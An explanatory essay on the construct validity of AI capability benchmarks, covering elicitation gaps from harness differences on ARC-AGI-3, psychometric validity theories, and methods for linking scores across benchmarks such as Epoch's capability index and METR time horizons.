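# Construct validity of AI capability evaluations when elicitation fails at high capability

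## What does a capability score claim, and when is the claim valid?

An AI capability evaluation is one or more tests from which people draw a conclusion about what an AI system can do. Developers use these evaluations to compare models and to decide where to put further training. Lawmakers have begun to use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it did in one test. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from scores. Whether that inference holds is a question of validity. Psychologists have argued over validity since at least the 1950s, because they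 also have to infer traits such as intelligence and anxiety.

Two results from September 2026 show how large the inference from a score to a capability can be. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. As Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan its actions, all without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act during a test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves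 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The same model's scores on the same benchmark differed by about 37 percentage points, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

### From items passed to behaviour elsewhere

Someone who reads "62.7%" and concludes that Astra copes fairly well with unfamiliar situations has made several inferences. ARC Prize recorded how particular runs of particular games went. Treating that record as Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 assumes that the scoring rule credits the right things and that other runs, and other games of the same design, would have gone about as well. Inferring a capability from that performance, something like learning hidden rules by trying things out, also assumes that the harness let the model perform as well as it could, and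 that the model scored points by learning rules rather than by some trick peculiar to these games.

The last inference is from the capability to behaviour in other settings, and readers make it very easily. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation on the model's "ability to navigate and solve novel environments". A reader who does not know the benchmark is unlikely to realise that these environments are games.

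Research on testing people has a standard list of the steps in this chain. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the work of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, lists them as scoring, generalisation (from the score to performance in the test setting), extrapolation (to performance in the real world) and implications (the decisions people base on the score). The list has no separate step for capability between the test setting and the real world. For AI systems, capability should be a separate step, because a poor harness undermines the inference from score to capability.

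The further an inference goes beyond the test result, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, and they consider two conclusions: that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct, an attribute they must infer from test results because they cannot observe it. Olympiad accuracy supports the textbook claim fairly well and the reasoning claim much less, and the textbook claim could still be true if the reasoning claim were false. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring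 operations and scales that people choose.

A score also has to fall where the test can tell systems apart. A benchmark's floor is the region near the bottom where weaker systems no longer score visibly lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a difference too small to rank the two models' rule-learning ability with confidence. The foundation also reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the models had played. The ceiling is the region at the top where better systems no longer score visibly higher. Astra has reached it with the Provider Adapter, since even a much stronger model could gain only a tenth of a point.

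### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Elicitation means getting a system to perform at its best through prompts, tools, a computing budget and sometimes further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the system's measured performance and the best it could have achieved. Nobody knows that best performance, so evaluators can only set a lower bound on the gap, by finding a setup that scores higher. For Astra with the Standard harness, the gap is at least 37 points.

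Whether those points count as a gap depends on the conditions in the capability claim. Buntz describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral, meaning that it gives no developer's model special treatment. If the claim concerns what Astra can do in that kind of setup, 62.7% is a fair figure. If it concerns what Astra can do with the memory its own developer supplies, 62.7% is far too low. Comparisons can mislead when people leave these conditions out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. It acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without a caveat. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning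 effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already run into this problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which the official leaderboard showed no frontier model getting past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI was reporting on its own model and picked the game for display, which would matter a good deal for an estimate of Sol's average performance. It matters very little for whether Sol can solve this game, because one legitimate success is enough to show that it can, whoever chose the game. The failures on the leaderboard had left that question open, and would have done so however many there were.

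A system can fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the elicitation didn't bring it out, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the capability, and let e be the probability that the elicitation brings it out if it is there. Assume that a system without the capability never passes. After a pass, the probability that the system has the capability is 1, however poor the elicitation. After a failure, it is p(1 − e) / (1 − pe). If p is 50%, a failure under good elicitation (e = 0.9) lowers the probability to about 9%, but a failure under poor elicitation (e = 0.3) lowers it only to about 41%. Repeating the test with the same harness may not help much, since the failures may all share one cause. So if elicitation gets harder as systems get stronger, failures become weaker evidence that a system lacks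 a capability, and this happens for the systems where a failed test would be most reassuring.

The word "legitimate" stands in for a strong assumption, that a system without the capability never passes. A model may pass without the capability because it saw the answers in training or because it exploits a flaw in the test. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used two terms that cover errors in both directions. Construct-irrelevant difficulty is anything unrelated to the capability being tested that makes a test harder for some people, such as dense prose in a test of subject knowledge, and it makes their scores invalidly low. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores invalidly high, as when a sight-reading test happens to use a piece that some of the musicians have practised. In AI evaluations, a bad harness is an example of construct-irrelevant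 difficulty, and leaked test questions are an example of construct-irrelevant easiness.

Even a legitimate success shows only that a model can do a task, not that it usually does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from outputs the model was unlikely to produce. The model could do the tasks but would probably fail on any given attempt. An evaluator worried about a dangerous capability may care mainly about whether the model can succeed at all, while someone considering it for a job will want to know how often it succeeds.

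### The evidence for construct validity

Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases where testers have no outside standard that fully defines the quality they want to measure. Testers can check a typing test by watching people type, but they have no comparable check for a test of anxiety or reasoning.

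Some of the evidence concerns content, meaning whether the tasks represent everything the construct covers. Cronbach and Meehl describe the procedure as defining a universe of items and then sampling from it systematically. Flaws in the sampling can be easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made only of these questions would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which such models struggle with.

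Convergent evidence is agreement between measures that should agree, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures that should not. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might just as well measure academic ambition. They then add that X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, and close to 0 with social class and vocational aims. The near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones because they make it hard to argue that X measures ambition.

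Squaring such correlations can put bounds on the share of a test's variance, the spread in its scores, that the construct accounts for. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share, which would then lie between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but Cronbach and Meehl thought it more useful to state a degree of validity than to declare that a test "is valid".

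Predictive evidence comes from giving a test and later comparing the scores with an outcome of interest. An employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test cares only about what it predicts about the job, not about their skill with blocks. This kind of evidence can miss poor elicitation. If the same bad setup produces both the test scores and the later outcome, the two will agree well even though the model could have done better at both.

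Cronbach and Meehl also cite the psychologist Gulliksen's point that a test is working as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score. The same distinction applies to elicitation, with a harness in place of the coaching. The argument over Astra's two scores could then be settled by an experiment that checks whether retained reasoning and condensed history help as much in work outside the games as they did inside them.

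### Three accounts of what validity is

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, or nomological network. Some of the laws relate constructs to one another, and others relate constructs to observable things. A construct has no scientific standing unless its network includes some laws of the second kind. Two procedures that look nothing alike can measure the same thing if the network ties both to one construct. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in quite different ways, but they call both temperature because theory connects them. People who use a construct must share substantially the same network. If one psychologist counts only overt assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade one but not the other that a test measures aggressiveness. Cronbach and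 Meehl concede that a thin network also leaves the construct vague. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers followed their advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures therefore remains unknown.

Messick and Kane shift attention from the construct to what people do with the score. Messick attaches validity to the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them, including their social consequences, rather than to the test itself. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator first writes out the interpretive argument, which is the chain of inferences and assumptions from the score to the conclusion or decision. The evaluator then builds a validity argument by examining whether that chain is plausible, concentrating on its most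 doubtful links. Kane feared that without such a guide, testers would collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. Applied to an AI evaluation, the method would require the evaluator to state and defend the assumption that the harness brought out the model's best performance. Borsboom and other critics find the account too broad because it includes ethics and policy in the concept of validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that it gives little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is.

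Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses even though the model was the same, so a difference in the model's attributes cannot have caused the gap. On this definition, either the attribute belongs to the model and harness together, or scores from different harnesses cannot jointly be a valid measure of it. Freiesleben's doubt concerns the first condition, that the attribute exists. It is unclear to him what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. Research into models' internal mechanisms might eventually answer this, but so far it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours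 such as addition.

These accounts are closer than their defenders' disputes suggest. Ramminger and Jacobs observe in *Primacy of theory?* that Cronbach and Meehl, like Borsboom's group, treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement. Freiesleben reports proposals to combine all three accounts, though he prefers the network account for language models, and others dispute that choice.

### How benchmark papers define and justify what they measure

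Bean and colleagues examined how much of this work the builders of language-model benchmarks do. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every paper, a reviewer recorded the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the evidence for the paper's claims.

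Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about two papers in five offered a widely accepted definition. In 61.2% of cases, the definition described a combination of abilities, which makes a single total score hard to interpret unless the paper also measures each ability separately.

Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets, another 27.0% did so in part, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two models reflects more than chance.

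Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The standard for evidence was low, since the count included papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers, 35.2%, compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is a stricter sign of validity and the comparison needed for convergent evidence.

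The review examines one benchmark at length, GSM8K, which is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and answers are scored by exact match. Bean and colleagues call it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they have reservations about extending that interpretation to logical reasoning. They also point out that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

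The counts are less precise than their decimals imply. Most papers had one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corpus also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The review is mostly about the tests and covers elicitation only in minor points, such as the advice to build a calculator into GSM8K so that scores do not vary with the testing setup.

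A benchmark could meet every one of the review's recommendations and still leave open whether its scores can be combined with those from other tests and extrapolated to higher capability. Putting scores from different tests on a common scale makes sense only if the tests measure the same thing and elicitation worked about equally well for every system on the scale. Extrapolating from that scale to stronger systems and harder tasks extends it into a range where the elicitation gap may widen without anyone noticing. People also use one word, such as "reasoning", for whatever separates a model that scores 0.43% from one that scores 99.9%, even when the two scores come from different harnesses and nobody has yet shown that the word names the same attribute at both levels.

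## How are scores from different tests put on one scale?

No single benchmark can rank every AI model, because each has a floor and a ceiling. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning. To compare models across this range, evaluators have to relate scores on one test to scores on another, which educational testers call linking.

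Test developers have been putting scores from different tests on one scale for about a century. During the First World War, the US Army selected recruits with an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, which came in several forms to prevent cheating. Its developers assigned questions to the forms at random, checked how hard each form was, and treated raw scores on the forms that passed this check as interchangeable (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). AI evaluators start from a much worse position because different groups write benchmarks on different subjects, and often make new ones deliberately harder once models have mastered the old ones.

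### What each kind of link permits

The statistician Holland divides methods of linking test scores into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Equating supports the strongest claim, since it lets a testing programme report scores from two forms of a test as if everyone had taken the same form. Linear equating matches the forms' means and standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores spread), so a score one standard deviation above the mean on form X becomes the score one standard deviation above the mean on form Y. Equipercentile equating matches ranks instead, treating scores at the same percentile on the two forms as equivalent (National Research Council, *Technical Aspects of Links*, 1999).

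Anyone can do this arithmetic on any two sets of scores, so it can't justify the claim. Moses lists six requirements that Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, assembled from earlier work. Both forms must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. The conversion from form X to form Y must be the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X, and it must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. Finally, test-takers at every level of ability must have no reason to prefer one form over the other. This helps explain the reliability requirement, because a weak candidate hoping for a lucky result would prefer the less reliable form even if both were equally hard on average. Moses describes the requirements as aspirations that real pairs of forms are unlikely to meet perfectly.

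Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same benchmark but don't meet the requirement of equal conditions. School tests have had a milder version of this problem. Moses reports that studies for two large assessment programmes, one American and one international, found that questions were harder for fourth and eighth graders when they answered them on a computer.

Concordance is a form of scale aligning for tests that measure similar things but follow different specifications, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admissions exams. Testers can use the same arithmetic as for equating, but the result supports fewer conclusions. A concordance table pairs SAT and ACT scores that the same share of a group reached. Testers can't use it to determine what a particular student with a given SAT score would have got on the ACT, because that student may be better at one exam than the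 other. The table might also be different for another group of students.

Vertical scaling is scale aligning for tests designed to differ in difficulty, such as exams for successive school grades. The Binet–Simon intelligence test of 1905 had separate sets of tasks for children of different ages, from 3 to 13. In 1925 the psychologist Louis Thurstone put all of these tasks on one continuous scale, which showed that they bunched together at some levels and were scarce at others. A vertical scale lets testers follow growth from one year to the next. It doesn't make the tests interchangeable, since an exam for eight-year-olds is a poor measure of a strong fourteen-year-old's ability. Measuring AI progress over several years is a vertical scaling problem.

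Prediction has the fewest requirements. Suppose scores on test X average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, scores on test Y average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the two correlate at 0.6. Linear alignment turns a 70 on X, two standard deviations above the average, into a 700 on Y. The best linear prediction multiplies the distance from the average by the correlation:

predicted Y = 500 + 0.6 × (100 / 10) × (70 − 50) = 620

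The prediction is lower than 700 because a very high score on X usually comes partly from luck or from skills that Y doesn't test. Predictions also can't be reversed, so for someone who scored 620 on Y, the best prediction on X is about 57, not 70. According to Moses, testers need a sample of people who took both tests to make such a prediction, and the prediction is most accurate for people like those in the sample.

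In all of these links, a low average may mean a hard test or a weak group of test-takers. Testers can separate the two by giving both tests to the same people or by assigning people to the tests at random. Otherwise they need an anchor, which is a system, item or benchmark common to two data sets that ties their scales together. A fixed AI model can take many tests without getting tired or learning from one to the next. But runs cost money, developers withdraw old models, and there is little point in running a new model on a test that its predecessors already passed. AI evaluators therefore depend mostly on overlaps, where some models took both tests and others took only one.

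### The Epoch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. In Georg Rasch's 1960 version, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Other versions add a slope for each question, which determines how sharply the question distinguishes people just above its difficulty from people just below.

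In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply almost the same model to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The team came from the research organisation Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch's public ranking of models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same equation.

They begin with a simple assumption. If a benchmark is far too hard for a model, the model scores 0%, and if it is far too easy, the model scores 100%. In between, the score rises roughly in a straight line as capability increases. Ho and colleagues expect the changes from one region to the next to be gradual, so they replace the line and its two corners with a smooth S-shaped curve:

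score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The link function is the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's capability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D, into an expected score. C and D are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so α is large. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score rises slowly with capability, so α is small.

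Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So a gain of 20 points on one benchmark can represent the same rise in capability as a gain of 47 points on another.

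Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line with its sharp corners, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so there is almost no reason to prefer either on fit. Neither shape allows for random guessing, which earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, or for errors in the answer key, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

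### Why somebody has to choose the zero and the unit

Expected scores depend only on α(C − D), where α is the slope, C is capability and D is difficulty. They stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, because the differences don't change, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, just as weather data can't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

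Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65 (the last two at their high reasoning settings). Epoch defines the scale of its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no error margins, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

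Zero therefore doesn't mean an absence of capability, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet just because its score is 15% higher. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves. The relative sizes of gaps between scores, however, don't depend on the choice of zero and unit, so o1-mini would be about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 under any other choice. Epoch also makes a stronger claim, that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That claim depends on having chosen the right link function.

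### A worked example

Suppose evaluators have two tests, A and B, and three models, X, Y and Z. They set D = 0 and α = 1 for test A, which defines the scale. They ran models X and Y on both tests, but model Z only on test B.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 18% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 82% | 3 |

To get from scores to capabilities, the evaluators turn the formula round:

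ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the logit of the score. On test A, the right-hand side is C. For X, ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, so X has a capability of 1. For Y, ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, so Y has a capability of 2.

We can now use these two models to find test B's difficulty and α. Y scored 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals Y's capability, which is 2. X has a capability of 1 and scored 18%, which has a logit of ln(0.18 / 0.82), or about −1.5. So −1.5 = α × (1 − 2), and α is about 1.5. Model Z scored 82% on B, which has a logit of about +1.5. So 1.5 = 1.5 × (C − 2), and Z's capability, C, is 3.

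Z never took test A, but it now has a place on A's scale. The result implies that Z would score about 95% on test A, which the evaluators could check.

The evaluators needed both X and Y because test B has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, and each bridging model supplies one equation. With only Y, they would know that B's difficulty is 2 but not its slope. Z's capability would then be about 5 if the slope were 0.5, and 2.5 if the slope were 3. With only X, they could not determine even the difficulty. The two bridging models also have to differ in capability. Two copies of Y would both score 50% and leave the slope unknown. Two nearly equal models would be almost as unhelpful, because a small error in either score would cause a large error in the slope.

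Poor elicitation of a bridging model can put a different model in the wrong place on the scale. Suppose Y could have scored 73% on test B with a better harness, and every other score in the table is right. With that score, the evaluators would have estimated B's difficulty at 1.6 and its slope at 2.5, which would put Z at about 2.2. Because they got only 50% out of Y, B looked harder than it is and they put Z at 3, even though they tested Z properly.

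### The scores behind the scale

With real data the equations never agree exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one-fifth of the 6,802 scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. From these they had to estimate 253 numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two values they had fixed by convention. They used least squares, which takes a computer a few seconds. This method finds the values that minimize the total squared difference between expected and actual scores, and they added a small penalty on large values.

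Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models on the same benchmark. Where a model had several results under different settings, the team used the highest, which reduces the elicitation gap but favours models tested in more ways. The team excluded agents built for one benchmark. It also excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because they add little information about how the tests relate to each other.

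Because the fit uses whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves and entering both would make it count almost twice as much, without adding any evidence. Modeling individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks publish only averages, and Ho and colleagues wanted to include as many kinds of task as possible.

The estimates were fairly stable under the changes that Ho and colleagues tried. Using a different benchmark to define the scale changed the models' positions on it very little. When the team dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate of yearly progress at the frontier was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the full data. The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less reliable because few models have scored well on them, and the team thinks these estimates are probably too high.

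Epoch has since switched the public index to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single best value. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on the same range. This keeps out models whose results nearly all lie at the floor or the ceiling.

In Holland's terms, this is scale aligning rather than equating, because the 38 benchmarks don't measure one narrow construct and the testing conditions varied. The benchmarks include mathematics exams, software repair and guessing where a photograph was taken. The scale resembles vertical scaling because the tests differ greatly in difficulty, and concordance because they differ in content. Evaluators can use it to estimate where a model stands relative to others, but not to replace a model's missing coding score with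 a mathematics score at the same point on the scale.

### Fixing some benchmarks first

In the Epoch model, every score can affect every estimate. If Y does badly on test B because of a poor harness, the fit may lower Y's estimated capability as well as raise B's estimated difficulty. The change in Y's estimate then affects the estimates for every other benchmark Y took. One way to limit this effect is to fix the properties of some trusted benchmarks before adding later data.

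In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) puts scores from different tests on one scale to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. His data contain 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. He chose ten benchmarks as anchors, using a rule he had fixed beforehand. Each needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, to connect older models with newer ones, and its scores for the newer models had to vary enough to tell them apart. The ten include WinoGrande and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

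Zhu first estimated the difficulties and slopes of the ten anchors using only their own scores, with GPQA Diamond defining the scale's zero and unit. He then held those values fixed while he estimated the difficulties and slopes of the other 54 benchmarks and the capabilities of all the models. A new benchmark with a few odd scores can still get the wrong difficulty, but it can't change the anchors' values.

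Zhu acknowledges that any fault in the anchors affects the entire scale. Six of the nine anchors he could test behaved differently for models of equal estimated capability released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. When he refitted the scale without those six, the ranking of models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the spacing between models changed much more. The annual fall in the price of a given capability shrank from about 59% to 32% when he treated the capability estimates as exact. Under the method he had planned in advance, which allows for errors in the estimates, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

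Epoch also uses fixed values in its separate indices for fields such as mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch takes the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores on the selected benchmarks. A mathematics index made this way therefore depends on difficulties that Epoch estimated partly from tests of other subjects.

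### Measuring difficulty without AI scores

Epoch and Zhu both infer how hard a benchmark is from how well AI models do on it. If poor elicitation makes all the models do badly, the benchmark looks harder than it is. Two other methods measure difficulty without relying on how well AI models do.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time that skilled people need to do a task. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with a set of mostly software tasks. The formula is:

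p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty.

For example, an invented model might have a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 0.7, with task length measured in base-2 logarithms so that each doubling counts as one unit. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model succeeds at it with probability σ(0.7 × 2), or about 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, and the model succeeds at it about 20% of the time. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

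In METR's formula, the slope β varies by model, not by test. A second model might also have a one-hour horizon but a β of 1.4, so its success rate would fall more sharply as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, compared with 15 for the first model. Two models can therefore have the same horizon at one success rate and different horizons at another. The Epoch model doesn't allow this kind of discrepancy, because in it a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark.

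Because METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, it doesn't need bridging models. It can compare two models that had no task in common, provided people have timed all the tasks, and a new model's results don't change the horizons of older ones. The scale is also in units of time, which people understand. But METR has to pay skilled people to do long tasks, and it has to assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. That often seems reasonable for programming, but copying a long table takes a person hours and a computer almost no time. Ho and colleagues point out that their own statistical model needs no assumption about task length, although its results are harder to interpret.

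*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions on 18 scales for demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of a particular field. A language model rates each question by applying a written rubric that describes the levels of each scale. The team then measures how the success rate of the model being tested falls as the level of a demand rises. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. This gives a profile of abilities instead of one number, which can show that a model is strong in reasoning and weak in specialist knowledge.

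The team tested the method on 15 large language models and 63 tasks, using the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. These predictions were better than those from methods that use the question's text without ratings, and the advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used to train the predictor. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that applies across tests. Like other predictive evidence, though, it can fail to reveal poor elicitation. The ratings also depend on the judgement of a language model, which has to recognise a high demand even in a question it can't answer.

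### How well Epoch's scale matches time horizons

Time horizons can provide convergent evidence for Epoch's scale. METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks in the Epoch data, so Ho and colleagues could compare their capability estimates with time horizons that METR had obtained separately. They chose about 60% of the models at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used the other 40% to validate it. They report an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The equation, with the horizon in minutes, is:

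time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so the horizon doubles about every 0.19 units. When Epoch launched its public index, it estimated that each doubling corresponded to about five points on the index.

The combined scale did better than most single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues caution that a very high R² is much easier to get with so few.

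Their own figure also rests on few models. They say that 13 models is around half the number available for the combined scale, which implies a total of about 26 and a validation group of about ten. A different random split might have given a noticeably different result.

Newer models also tend to do better on almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of AI capability will rise together over time. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between his own capability estimates and release dates, and notes that almost any competent measure would pass this kind of check. Part of the 0.85 must come from this shared trend. Something else probably contributes too, because scores on single benchmarks have risen over the same period, yet most of them predict time horizons less well. A more demanding test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those with higher capability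 estimates also have longer horizons.

Ho and colleagues fitted the line to predict horizons from capability, so it is a prediction in the educational testers' sense and doesn't reverse exactly. Estimating a model's capability from its horizon would require a different line. As with school exams, the prediction is also most trustworthy for test-takers like those in the original sample, here about 26 models released up to 2025.

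## What does a common scale assume, and do AI test results bear it out?

Epoch's scale gives each AI model one number for its capability. The usual interpretation of that number makes four assumptions. First, one number is enough to predict a model's scores on benchmarks with very different content. Second, two models with the same number have the same expected score on any given benchmark, whoever built them. Third, the link function, the S-shaped curve that turns capability into an expected score, is the right curve. Fourth, the choice of benchmarks doesn't depend on the models being tested. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and each failure undermines different uses of the scale.

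### One number per model

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. To see what it missed, they compared the scores implied by their fitted equation with models' actual scores. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, so the equation accounts for most of the variation on well-covered benchmarks. These figures are somewhat inflated because the equation was fitted to the same scores.

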